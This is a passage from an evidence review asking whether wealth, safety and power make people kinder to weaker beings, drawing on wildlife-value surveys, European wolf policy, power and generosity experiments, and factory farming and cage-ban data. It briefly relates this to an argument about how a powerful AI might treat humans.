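*How anthropomorphism is changing the social context of modern wildlife conservation* (Manfredo, Urquiza-Haas and colleagues, 2020) provides most of the evidence on the middle steps. It uses the national survey, which also asked whether people agreed with statements such as "animals have emotions" and "animals have free will" (The Wildlife Society, *Survey shows U.S. citizens increasingly humanize animals*). Agreement was strongly correlated with mutualist values. It was only weakly correlated with income, education and city life, so the paper concludes that these were not the immediate cause of anthropomorphism in individuals.

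They also partly tested the order of events. If seeing animals as human-like changes people's values, and those values then change their opinions on policy, values should account for most of the link between anthropomorphism and those opinions. The data fitted this pattern. But all the answers came from one survey at one time, and people who already love animals may be more willing to credit them with free will. The two scales also overlap somewhat, since a person who agrees that wildlife are like family is already describing animals in human terms.

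Other things besides safety affect how people see animals. Greer's *The Social Roots of Treating Animals Like People* describes a five-country study by Federica Amici and colleagues. People's experience with animals, their religion and their social integration predicted how much they anthropomorphised animals. Nobody has followed the same people as they moved from a farm to a city, or from a place with bears to one without, and measured each step as it happened.

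### Migration, generations and colonial history

A state's average attitude to wild animals can change without any resident changing their mind. The national report, as quoted by TribLive, names "population migration and generational replacement" as the main forces behind change at the state level. According to the report, people who grew up in the country rarely acquire new values by moving to the city. Their children may hold different values because they grow up among city people.

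Migration could have a fairly large effect. Half of Hispanic respondents and 43 per cent of Asian respondents were mutualists, compared with 32 per cent of white respondents. If the Hispanic share of a state's population rose by ten percentage points and the white share fell by the same amount, the share of mutualists would rise by about 1.8 points, even if nobody's values changed.

The generations also differ, as one would expect if people keep the values they learned when young. But mutualists became more common within each generation.

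| Generation, 19 states | Mutualists in 2004 | Mutualists in 2018 | Traditionalists in 2004 | Traditionalists in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1901–1927 | 15.5% | 19.1% | 42.6% | 36.2% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 20.7% | 27.5% | 41.6% | 35.6% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 25.5% | 31.7% | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 30.3% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 34.7% | 41.5% | 33.2% | 22.2% |

The change in the oldest group is within the margin of error, because few of its members were still alive in 2018. The other groups changed too much for generational replacement to explain fully. Some people will have joined each generation from elsewhere, and the first survey went out only by post, while the second also used online panels. Adults may also have changed their minds more than the theory allows. In *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation*, Manfredo, Bruskotter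 and colleagues argue that values usually stay stable for generations and shift abruptly only when people's surroundings change a great deal. They doubt that conservationists could cause such a shift by campaigning for it.

Wealth and safety look less important in a wider comparison. Manfredo, Teel and colleagues surveyed 18,477 people in 33 countries between 2021 and 2023 for *Enduring cultural legacies affect Euro-American wildlife values* (2026). Mutualist values prevailed in Latin America, while domination values were more common in the United States and Canada, which are much richer. Britain and northern Europe leaned more towards domination than southern Europe did, according to Oxford Brookes University's *Research traces American wildlife values to European colonization* (2026).

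The researchers attribute much of the difference to which countries colonised the Americas. They found that attitudes depended on whether a country had British or Iberian origins, whether its culture was Protestant or Catholic, and how many Indigenous people lived there before colonisation. In their view, Indigenous and Iberian ideas about nature were compatible enough to merge. This is compatible with the claim that Americans became more sympathetic to wildlife as they grew safer, since sympathy can start low and still rise. But differences in wealth and safety cannot be the main reason some peoples have more sympathy for wild animals than others.

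### Large carnivores and modern life

The link with danger is more explicit in research on large carnivores. In *Modernization, Risk, and Conservation of the World's Largest Carnivores*, Bruskotter, Vucetich and colleagues (2017) propose that a society's tolerance of carnivores depends on the risks and benefits the animals bring and on who gets them. They also propose that modernisation, meaning the growth of wealth, education and cities, reduces the risks, and that it has a lasting effect on conservation by changing a society's values.

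Only the third proposition requires a change in values. The researchers compared countries and found that large carnivores fared better where three features of modern life were more developed. They believed these features would reduce risk.

That comparison covers countries at a single point in time, so it can't show whether modernisation came before better protection or whether something else produced both. It also can't show that the effect lasts, because that would require following a country after the danger had returned. Another reason for caution is that western Europe killed nearly all its wolves while it was modernising.

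Even the direction of the link can vary locally. *Community attitudes towards Amur tigers (Panthera tigris altaica) and their prey species* (Li, Powell and colleagues, 2022) reports 2017 interviews with people from 139 households in Yanbian, a region of north-east China where tigers are coming back. The province that contains Yanbian had perhaps seven to nine tigers in 1998, and researchers identified 55 in the wider region between 2013 and 2018. Among the 120 people in the main analysis, those with higher incomes liked tigers, leopards and bears less. An income one standard deviation higher went with a score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower (standardised coefficient −0.217). Richer people were also more likely to say they had a right to use natural resources freely.

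Li and colleagues suggest that richer households disliked carnivores more because they relied more on cattle, which graze unguarded in the mountains from May to October. Tigers killed 180 cattle and 3 horses in one part of the region in 2017. However, the number of cattle a household owned did not predict its attitude, and the whole model explained only about 8 per cent of the differences between people. The result is too weak to overturn the American findings, but it fits the idea that attitudes depend on distance from danger, and that richer people are not always further away from it.

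People in Yanbian were fairly neutral about tigers and intensely disliked wild boar, which averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.83 for sika deer. Tigers are far more dangerous than boar, but they had caused most of these villagers much smaller losses. No one in the survey had been hurt by a big cat, and the government compensated nearly all the owners whose cattle tigers had killed. Boar had damaged the crops of 84 of the 87 households that reported crop losses, and compensation for crops was poor.

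### The wolf's return to Europe

Wolves were practically extinct across western and central Europe for parts of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but recovered under strict legal protection. Their numbers rose by 58 per cent between 2012 and 2022, according to Mongabay's *Human-wildlife coexistence with wolves in Europe requires a holistic approach* (2026). Di Bernardi and colleagues (2025) put the total at about 21,500, and estimated that wolves kill around 56,000 farm animals a year in the European Union, or about 0.02 per cent of the stock. Compensation costs governments an estimated 17 million euros a year, or about four cents per EU resident.

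The average loss matters little to a shepherd who loses thirty sheep in a night. Compensation may cover the dead animals but not the fences, the guard dogs or the hours spent searching for the rest of the flock. Farmers' organisations pressed for years for more freedom to shoot wolves, and in December 2023 the European Commission proposed lowering the wolf's protection status. A wolf had killed a pony belonging to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, the year before.

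The members of the Bern Convention, a wider European treaty on wildlife, voted for the change in December 2024. The European Union then amended its own law, and the amendment took effect in July 2025. Under the old rules, most member states had to ban the killing of wolves, with exceptions for cases such as serious damage to livestock. Now they may allow hunting as long as the population stays at "favourable conservation status", which means roughly that it is healthy and likely to remain so. They may also keep the stricter rules.

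Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca criticise the decision in *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union*. They describe a rushed consultation and evidence that supported a different conclusion, and they contrast the Union's choice at home with the conservation it pays for abroad. Defenders of the change reply that laws protecting rare animals should become less strict once the animals are no longer rare. On that view, Europeans might value wolves as much as ever but see less need to protect each one.

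The new law is weaker than the one it replaced, but governments that once paid bounties to exterminate wolves must still keep a healthy population, even where farmers would prefer none. This suggests that much of the change in values has survived the wolf's return. But the return has tested those values only mildly, because Europe is still rich and secure, the total losses are tiny, and most voters have barely been affected.

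### Living near wolves and far from them

If sympathy for wolves depends on distance from them, it should be weaker where they live. Manfredo and colleagues found this pattern in Washington State, where the coastal cities made the state as a whole lean towards mutualist values, but many of the areas with wolves leaned strongly towards domination. They found the opposite in Minnesota, where the state leaned towards domination but opinion was more evenly divided in much of the wolves' main range. Wolves never disappeared from northern Minnesota, so people there have had longer to get used to them.

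However, attitudes do not always improve with time. Dressel, Sandström and Ericsson (2015) combined 105 surveys of European attitudes to bears and wolves between 1976 and 2012. Attitudes to bears improved, but attitudes to wolves seemed to become less favourable the longer people had lived alongside them. Farmers and hunters liked wolves less than the general public did.

Rural people disagree about large carnivores. In 2023 the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals commissioned a survey of 10,000 rural residents in ten EU countries, and about two-thirds wanted large carnivores to remain strictly protected. In northern Belgium, which wolves recolonised in 2018, *Perspectives on wolves after their recolonization in Flanders, Belgium* found that non-hunters were generally positive about wolves and hunters almost uniformly negative. Owning livestock made only a small difference. Six characteristics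 explained about half of the variation in people's views, and by far the most important were whether people hunted and what they thought of hunting.

In Belgium, the return of wolves may have brought out an existing disagreement more than it changed anyone's mind, because people who hunt often held domination values long before wolves arrived. Resentment over the damage wolves do does not by itself explain the result there, though hunters may see wolves as competitors for deer, and Finnish hunters also mention attacks on their dogs and fears for their own safety.

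In Colorado, support for bringing back wolves was much lower in the vote than in a survey beforehand. *Public perspectives and media reporting of wolf reintroduction in Colorado* estimated that 84 per cent of people would vote in favour, 13 points more than in a 1994 survey and 18 more than in one from 2001, although the methods differed. In November 2020 the measure passed with just under 51 per cent. Most of its support came from cities and suburbs east of the mountains, but the state released the first wolves in December 2023 among the ranches to the west, so the majority had voted for a risk that fell mainly on other people.

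### The dispute in late 2026

Europe's wolves were still maintaining their numbers in 2026. Germany's latest official count found 288 territories and at least 1,682 wolves, according to *Wolf monitoring* (2026) from the animal-protection site Wild beim Wild, which described the population as barely growing. Nine wolves had been killed illegally, far fewer than died on the roads. Euronews' *La rebaja de protección del lobo aviva el debate en Italia* (2026) reports that the wolf's reduced legal protection has reopened an argument in Italy over coexistence and culling. The German version of the report, *3.500 Wölfe, 19 Angriffe* (2026), contrasts the 3,500 wolves with the 19 attacks and discusses what lies behind the panic.

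Bears may be next. Jurnalul's *12 țări UE, în coaliția anti-urși* (2026) reports that attacks in Romania increased this year as bear numbers grew, and that 12 EU countries have joined what it calls an anti-bear coalition. Bears are a harder test than wolves because they have killed a number of people in Romania in recent decades.

Sweden is now testing how few wolves the amended law will allow. Each member state sets a reference value, the number of animals it considers enough for a healthy population, and a lower value leaves more room for hunting. Johansson (2026) reports in *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik* that in late November 2026 the European Commission again told Sweden its value was too low, and questioned even a new figure of 220 wolves. Less than three years earlier, the Commission had proposed loosening the restrictions on shooting wolves.

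## What experiments show about power and kindness in individual people

Surveys about wolves and tigers can't separate the effect of power from the other effects of living in a rich, safe place. Psychologists can isolate the effect of power on a small scale by giving some people power at random and watching how they treat others. These experiments usually last an hour or less, and the weaker party is almost always another person.

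### How psychologists make people feel powerful

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) collected 106 experimental results. In 66 of them, people recalled a time when they had power over someone or imagined themselves in a powerful role. In 29, researchers gave one person more control than another, for example by making one the other's boss in a role-play. The remaining 11 used subtler cues, such as words about power hidden in a puzzle, or asked people to adopt an expansive posture.

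These methods mostly change how much power people feel they have. Someone who has just written about being captain of the hockey team has no more control over anyone than before. People in the comparison group have often recalled a time when somebody had power over them, so a difference between the groups could come from their feeling powerless as much as from the other group feeling powerful.

Actual power may affect people differently from the feeling of power. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 154 studies, some of which measured people's rank or position and others how powerful they felt. Felt power accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in bold behaviour that the two kinds of power explained together. When Wei and Jiao controlled for felt power, people with more actual power were more cautious.

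Most of this research starts from the approach–inhibition theory, which the psychologist Dacher Keltner and his colleagues proposed in 2003. According to the theory, powerful people have access to many rewards and face little interference from others, so they pay more attention to what they could gain, think more quickly and less carefully, feel better, and act with less restraint. People without power watch for threats, feel anxious and hold back. Power therefore frees people to act on what they already want, which may or may not include helping others.

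*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, is the largest test of the theory. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 813 samples and 269,534 people. The results largely supported the theory, and power seemed to affect behaviour mainly through people's emotions. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, lists helping others and speaking up among the things that powerful people do more, along with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

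Wei and Jiao found a similar mixture. Power correlated at 0.21 with desirable kinds of boldness, such as speaking up and innovating, and at 0.19 with undesirable kinds, such as dishonesty and aggression. Helping fell slightly as power rose, but the correlation of −0.07 was not quite statistically significant. Wei and Jiao counted helping as inhibited behaviour, which power should reduce under the theory, whereas Sabey treats it as something power can encourage, so the theory can fit either result.

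The literature on power experiments as a whole contains real effects, although psychologists have had trouble repeating some well-known experiments. Galinsky, Turek and colleagues (2024), in *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?*, checked 270 statistically significant results from power experiments. If researchers had obtained these results by chance or selective analysis, many of the p-values would lie just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but most were much lower. This method leaves out every experiment that found no significant effect, and it doesn't show how large the average effect on kindness is.

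### Does feeling powerful make people more helpful?

The meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues is the better source for that. It covers 14,871 people and includes 17 theses as well as journal articles. They measured each effect as g, the number of standard deviations between the averages of the high-power and low-power groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiments | Number of effects | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
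|---|---|---|---|
| All | 106 | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.11 |
| Others could see the helpful act | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to the helper | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

On average, people who felt powerful were about as helpful as people who felt powerless. Individual results varied widely, from −2.20 to 1.89, and chance explains only a small part of that spread. The participants' age, sex and culture made no significant difference, nor did the method researchers used to induce the feeling of power.

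In experiments by Yao Qi and colleagues, people who felt powerful donated more than people who felt powerless if the charity would publish donors' names, but less if it would not. Zhu and colleagues think that powerful people focus more on their own goals and reputation, so they help when helping makes them look good or benefits them in some other way.

The visibility result is weaker than it looks, however. All ten effects for visible acts come from East Asian samples and a handful of research teams. Four come from an unpublished thesis and a published paper whose experiments have the same group sizes and proportions of women, so the meta-analysis may have counted two experiments twice. The other six are still positive, between 0.45 and 1.04. But in five of the ten, the appeal also stressed benefits to the helper, so it is hard to tell whether people responded to the audience or to those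 benefits.

If the pattern is real, it is evidence against the idea that power itself makes people kind. Stronger people would treat weaker ones well while watched by others whose opinion they cared about, and might treat them worse once those observers had gone.

### Power without status

Powerful people usually have status too, meaning that others respect and admire them. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by studying helpful acts that would not improve a person's reputation or might even damage it.

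In experiments with 824 people, those in high-power roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help even when this would hurt their reputation. In one of these experiments, people in high-power roles were also more willing to do so than people in low-power roles. In another study, 150 people made anonymous choices in a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. People who saw themselves as more powerful gave away more, while people who saw themselves as higher in status gave away less.

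This is some of the best evidence that power can make people kinder, because helping couldn't improve the helpers' reputations and could have harmed some of them. The anonymous dictator game also conflicts with the earlier meta-analysis, in which power was linked, on average, to less kindness when acts were unseen. One possible reason is that many of those earlier experiments were cooperation games, in which a player who cooperates may lose out to a partner who doesn't, a risk the dictator doesn't face. But the dictator game had only 150 players, and because the researchers measured how powerful people felt instead of changing it, generous people may simply have felt more powerful.

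Sun, Guo and colleagues report in *Status Facilitates Cooperative Behaviour in Public Goods Games by Enhancing Perspective-Taking* that people with higher status cooperated more, apparently because they were more inclined to consider others' points of view. People may be generous to a group that admires them but slow to risk its approval for someone else. Hadar and colleagues found something like this on Twitter, where users with higher status took longer to speak up for a good cause.

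### Social class and helping

Social class can last a lifetime, unlike the feeling of power created in a laboratory experiment. It combines income, education and job prestige, so it reflects security at least as much as power over others.

In *Having less, giving more* (2010), Paul Piff and his colleagues reported four studies in which lower-class people were more generous than higher-class people. They reasoned that people who live with more threats and fewer resources learn to look after one another. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle pointed out in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (2015) that research outside psychology had mostly found no such pattern. In their own much larger samples, richer households gave a greater percentage of their income to charity. In the surveys about nature, by contrast, willingness to pay generally grew more slowly than income.

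*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Junhui Wu, covers 471 studies and more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. People from higher classes were slightly more helpful, with a correlation of 0.065. Class therefore accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in how much people help.

*People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) reports that social class had a correlation of 0.079 with actual prosocial behaviour and 0.039 with good intentions. The paper interprets this to mean that the classes differ mainly in their ability to help, and may be about equally well disposed towards others. This interpretation fits the Dutch experiment with misdelivered letters, where the pressures of poverty explained part of the gap between rich and poor households in returning them.

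Even this small link depends on how researchers measured helping, as the study's *Supplemental Material* shows.

| Measure of helping | Correlation with social class |
|---|---|
| Helpful behaviour that participants or people who knew them reported | 0.104 |
| Helpful behaviour that researchers observed | 0.016 |
| Helping through or for organisations | 0.082 |
| Helping strangers | 0.015 |
| Helping acquaintances | −0.045 |

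Exaggeration by richer people can't fully explain the correlation between class and helpfulness, because across all the studies, reports by parents, teachers and colleagues gave nearly the same correlation as people's own reports. Laboratory games may miss much of the help that money makes possible, such as a large gift to a hospital. As with felt power, people from higher classes were more helpful mainly in public. The correlation was 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private, though few studies compared the two.

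Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed Wu's data and argue that both sides of the old dispute were right. The tendency of higher-class people to help more was stronger when helping cost money, because poorer people could not afford it. It weakened or reversed when helping meant dealing directly with someone in need. Stark and colleagues think this is because working-class people depend more on those around them, for childcare or repairs for example, and so feel more connected to them. If so, growing rich makes it easier to afford to help but also removes one reason to do so.

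### Power as an amplifier

Sabey's comparison with caffeine expresses an older idea, that power strengthens a person's existing dispositions. The classic evidence comes from *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001), by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh. They distinguished between communally minded people, who respond to what others need, and exchange-minded people, who keep track of what they give and get back. They expected communally minded people to associate power with responsibility and exchange-minded people to associate it with self-interest.

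In one of three studies, students sat either in a professor's chair or in the visitor's chair across the desk. They chose which of several tasks to do themselves and which to leave for another student. Communally minded students took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while exchange-minded students took on less.

If power makes some people more helpful and others less, its average effect could be zero. For example, if power raised helping by 0.4 standard deviations in half of a group and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the group's average would not change, even though power affected everyone in it. This may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found almost no overall effect but wide differences between experiments.

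They could not check it, because most of the experiments had not recorded how much participants cared about being moral or how responsible they felt for others. The differences they could explain came from the situation, such as whether anyone was watching. Some psychologists therefore think power makes people pursue whatever goal the situation suggests. Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson, for instance, found that people in powerful roles felt more solidarity with their subordinates after being reminded of their responsibilities. The studies by Chen and her colleagues were also small by today's standards, and used the kind of subtle cue whose effects have been hardest to replicate.

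So the evidence supports a broad version of the idea better than a narrow one. Power seems to make people act more freely on their goals, but those goals may come from their character, their job or the wording of a charity appeal. In either version, power does not make people care about someone they were indifferent to. Some of Andreoni and Miller's students kept everything for themselves however cheap it was to give. If power only amplifies the goals people already have, such people will use it to get more of what they want without benefiting anyone weaker.

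### Bosses and kings

Few of these experiments let a person with power take everything the others had. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) gave some students that ability in a game that researchers have since adapted for language models. The 280 participants played in groups of four, and each group played once, in one of two settings.

In the first setting, a public good, each player starts with 10 dollars and can put any of it into a group fund. The experimenters triple the fund and share it equally. If x_i is what player i puts in, that player ends up with

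10 − x_i + (3/4) × (the total that all four put in).

Each dollar a player puts in costs that player 25 cents and gives each of the other three 75 cents. Each player leaves with 30 dollars if everyone puts in everything, and with 10 if nobody puts in anything.

In the second setting, a commons, the fund starts with 120 dollars and players decide how much to take. Each player may take up to 30 dollars but gains only 1 dollar for every 3 taken. The best and worst results for the group are the same as in the first setting, but the money starts in the shared fund instead of with the players.

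In the basic game, all four players choose at once. In the boss version, three players choose first, and the fourth, the boss, sees their choices before choosing under the same limits. A king also goes last, but can take everything in the fund. Players did not know who else was in their group, and the payment method kept their choices private from the experimenters too.

The table shows the average results in dollars of the group fund. Each earlier player could put in or leave at most 30 dollars, after tripling.

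| Version | What each earlier player put in or left | What the last player did |
|---|---|---|
| Public good with a boss | 16.44 | Put in 10.62 |
| Public good with a king | 15.84 | Took 0.63 |
| Commons with a king | 13.41 | Took 18.16 |

The figure for kings in the commons game counts only what they took beyond the 30 dollars that any player could take. The other three players left about 40 dollars they could have taken, and kings took nearly half of it on average. In the public goods game, kings could take about 47 dollars that others had contributed, but the generous kings put in almost as much as the greedy ones took out.

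Kings behaved worse than bosses, but being king didn't necessarily make them greedier. Cox and colleagues point out that the same preferences could produce both results. The worst a selfish boss can do is contribute nothing, while a king's greater power lets an equally selfish person take what others contributed.

The difference between the two kinds of king is more surprising, because both could end up with the same payoffs. Cox and colleagues attribute it to how the earlier players' choices looked to the king. Other players gave the money in the public fund, so a king has reason to be grateful. The commons starts full, and the king sees that the others have already taken some. Kings may therefore have been punishing people for taking, even though those people left about as much as contributors gave in the other game.

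Each king version had only 19 groups, even after the researchers doubled the original number to check that the difference wasn't a fluke. The extra groups make the averages more reliable, but adding data after seeing a result also makes it easier to reach statistical significance by chance.

In these games, groups with a boss earned less on average than groups of equals. Groups with a king earned even less, and did worst in the commons game, partly because the other three members contributed less, or took more, when they knew a king would move after them.

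### Brief power over equals

Laboratory experiments give participants power for only a few minutes, over a few dollars. An hour in the laboratory is long enough for power to change what people notice or feel, but probably too short for it to change what they value. Inglehart's theory, for example, concerns people who grew up secure, so experiments can't test it directly because experimenters can't control how participants grew up.

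The kings were also students ruling over other students, any of whom might have been king instead, so they could easily imagine being in the weaker position. The owner of a factory farm has less reason to imagine being a hen, so the experiments may well overstate how considerate the powerful are towards those very different from them. Most participants could also expect someone to judge them, if only the experimenter. The game with kings removed most of that pressure, and the kings took a good deal from the commons.

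Few of the experiments varied security separately from power. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead did so in 2010 by telling some leaders that their position was safe and others that they might lose it. Among people who strongly wanted to dominate others, leaders who might lose their position were more likely to withhold useful information from their own group and to treat a talented member as a rival. Leaders whose position was safe mostly worked for the group. This supports the idea that security makes the powerful less harmful, but even the insecure leaders stopped undermining their group when it had to compete with another.

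## Farmed and working animals in rich societies

People in rich countries have almost complete power over the hens that lay their eggs, and nothing to fear from them. Yet over the same decades in which rich societies came to protect whales and wolves, their farmers moved hens into cages and pigs into crates. Power and security are therefore not enough to make people protective, and the argument depends heavily on its third premise, that humans would be to AI what protected nature is to humans, rather than what livestock are.

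### More meat and more confinement

People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, and the number had been rising for sixty years. The figure, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), doesn't include fish or the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill because they will never lay. About nine in ten of the animals are chickens. In 2021 people killed 73 billion chickens, 1.4 billion pigs and 322 million cattle, Green Queen reports.

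People in richer countries generally eat more meat. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) puts the world total at 360 million tonnes a year, or about 45 kilograms per person. FAO's national figures, which include bone and waste, range from under 10 kilograms in Ethiopia and India to about 65 in China and more than 120 in the United States. Factors besides income also matter. The Japanese eat about half as much meat as Americans, and many Indians avoid it for religious reasons.

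The number of animals has grown faster than the weight of meat because people now eat much more chicken. One steer yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so a person who replaces beef with chicken, perhaps to help the climate, causes far more animals to die.

When Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, American slaughterhouses were killing about three billion chickens a year. They now kill more than nine billion, roughly twice as many per person. Green Queen reports an estimate by the Sentience Institute, a research group, that 99 per cent of American farm animals lived on factory farms by 2017. The institute put the worldwide share at about three-quarters of farmed land animals. The American estimate is based on farm size, which is an imperfect guide to how well the animals live. But Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer* describes common conditions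 on such farms: chickens with legs too weak for their bodies, pigs whose tails are cut off without anaesthetic, and sows in crates too small to turn around in.

Confining farm animals may have made it easier to leave room for wild ones such as wolves. Raising chickens in sheds takes much less land per kilogram of meat than raising cattle on pasture, even counting the fields that grow the feed. Some of the European hills where wolves now live used to be grazing land.

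### Cage bans in Europe and the United States

Many people in rich countries object to this treatment, and some of their objections have led to laws. In 1999 the European Union decided to ban bare wire "battery" cages for hens from 2012. Thirteen member states missed the deadline, and the European Commission took Italy and Greece to court. Many farmers switched to "enriched" cages, which have a perch, a nesting area and slightly more room. These still held 135.2 million hens in 2025, or 34.5 per cent of the flock, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Enforcement has been weaker for pigs. Since the 1990s EU law has forbidden farmers to cut off pigs' tails routinely, but most European pigs still lose them.

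Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition to end cages altogether, and in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it never did. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to set a new timetable. That duty lasts only while the Commission still intends to act, so the judgment does not itself require a ban (Apelblat, 2026, *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*).

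By then the Commission had announced new dates. It plans rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) notes that the plan leaves out ducks and rabbits. FarmingUK expects the poultry proposal on 9 December. A leaked draft would give existing egg farms 12 years to remove their cages, possibly until 2040. After five years, it would also end the killing of male chicks, some 330 million of which are killed each year.

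The Commission estimates that both changes together would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more. Most Europeans could easily afford this, yet the changes may take two decades from the start of the campaign in 2018. Part of the delay is because farmers have to pay for new buildings long before they recover the money. But if people cared even moderately about hens, they would probably have found a way to cover that cost sooner.

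In the United States, no federal law regulates animals' living conditions on farms, and the federal law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens. Several states have set their own rules. California's Proposition 12 forbids shops to sell eggs, pork or veal from farms that confine hens, breeding sows or calves too tightly. It requires at least 24 square feet for each sow, compared with 14 in a typical crate. According to the Center for Humane Economy's campaign fact sheet *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), 63 per cent of voters in California supported Proposition 12, and 78 per cent in Massachusetts supported a similar measure.

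The pork industry challenged these laws and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. It then asked Congress to override them. The House of Representatives included an override in its farm bill, but a Senate committee rejected one by 11 votes to 10, as AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026) reports. On 6 December 2026 the leaders of both agriculture committees released a compromise bill without an override, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). Both chambers still have to vote on the bill. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such laws.

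Farms have changed more than the law requires. According to the fact sheet, over 45 per cent of American pork comes from farms without gestation crates, although California and Massachusetts buy only about 6 per cent of the country's pork. Some farms counted as crate-free still use crates for the first weeks of pregnancy. The share of American hens outside cages rose from about an eighth in 2016 to about two-fifths in 2024, largely because supermarkets and restaurant chains had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

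Massachusetts passed its law in 2016 with 78 per cent of the vote, when most shoppers were still buying eggs from caged hens. People may vote for better treatment than they pay for because a vote binds everyone. A shopper who buys the more expensive eggs helps very few hens, while a voter can help millions if enough others agree. Or voters may simply not think about the price. Either way, the votes are good evidence that many people care somewhat about farm animals, though these laws give the animals more room and barely change the number killed.

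### The animal welfare Kuznets curve

Cage bans might be the beginning of a general improvement. In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises in the early stages of a country's development and later falls. Other economists applied the idea to pollution, and Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, applied it to animals. On this view, people who escape poverty first buy more meat, which industrial farms supply cheaply. Once they have all the meat they want, they start to spend money on treating animals better. The simplest version is

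H = a + bY − cY²,

where H is the harm done to animals, Y is income per head, and b and c are positive. Harm rises until income reaches b/(2c) and then falls.

Total harm depends on how many animals people use and how badly they treat each one. If a country uses 50% more animals, it has to reduce the harm to each by a third to keep the total the same. Total harm could therefore keep growing even if a government passed a better welfare law every decade.

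The curve fits pets better than farm animals. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarises research that found little evidence of the curve, except possibly for companion animals. Scientists in high-income European countries experimented on more animals as incomes rose, but the increase showed signs of levelling off for cats and dogs.

Some comparisons between countries suggest that people start to eat fewer animals once average income reaches somewhere between $26,000 and $42,000 per person. One estimate for meat put the peak at $45,263, an income that only three of the 150 countries in the data had reached. With so few countries beyond the peak, the estimate can easily mislead, because the type of curve fitted to the data has to come down eventually. If meat consumption simply levelled off at high incomes, the curve would still show a fall that nobody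 had observed.

The evidence from individual countries is mixed. Germans ate about 61 kilograms of meat each in 2011 and about 52 in 2023, as the curve predicts, but Americans are richer and eat more meat than almost anyone. In Finland, the treatment of farm animals seems to have worsened over thirty years as incomes rose. Equality may matter more than average income, since Faunalytics reports that more equal rich countries ate less meat and had stricter welfare rules. But more equal American states did not have stricter rules.

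The evidence for the second half of the curve is reasonably good for laws and pets, but poor for the total number of animals that people confine and kill. Improving laws is easier than reducing that total, because a parliament can ban a kind of cage without asking anyone to eat fewer animal products.

### Moral concern in 36 countries

The hopeful half of the Kuznets curve would be more likely if people in rich countries cared about a wider range of beings. For *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues asked 6,665 people in 36 countries how much moral concern they had for 30 beings and things, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and plants. Participants placed each one in the inner circle of concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringe (1) or outside altogether (0). Total scores could range from 0 to 90 and averaged about 46.

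Differences between countries accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's scores, compared with 18 per cent in Franzen and Bahr's surveys of environmental concern. National income did not predict people's scores (estimated effect −0.56 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.26 to 1.14). Neither did a broader index of prosperity or the murder rate, which the researchers included because danger might make people care about fewer others.

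Trust mattered more. Within countries, people who trusted most others cared about a somewhat wider range of beings, and people who saw a large gap between rich and poor cared about a narrower range. Kirkland and colleagues can't say whether trust or concern came first, since caring about more beings might also make a person more trusting.

These results count against the idea that wealth and safety widen moral concern, but several features of the study weaken them. The participants came from universities and had an average age of about 22, so a Ugandan student and a Dutch one may have had more in common than their countries do. Income, prosperity and democracy tend to go together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a model that includes all three. The total score also combines concern for animals with concern for everyone else, so it might not change if people in rich countries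 cared more about cows and less about criminals.

### What happened to working horses

The history of horses shows what happens when animals stop being useful to people, which we can't learn from farmed animals because they are still useful. In the early twentieth century, American farmers and carters depended on horses and mules, and roughly a quarter of the country's cropland went to feeding them. Then tractors, lorries and cars took over the work. The table gives rounded figures from the agricultural census and the Department of Agriculture.

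| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25 million | 0.25 million |
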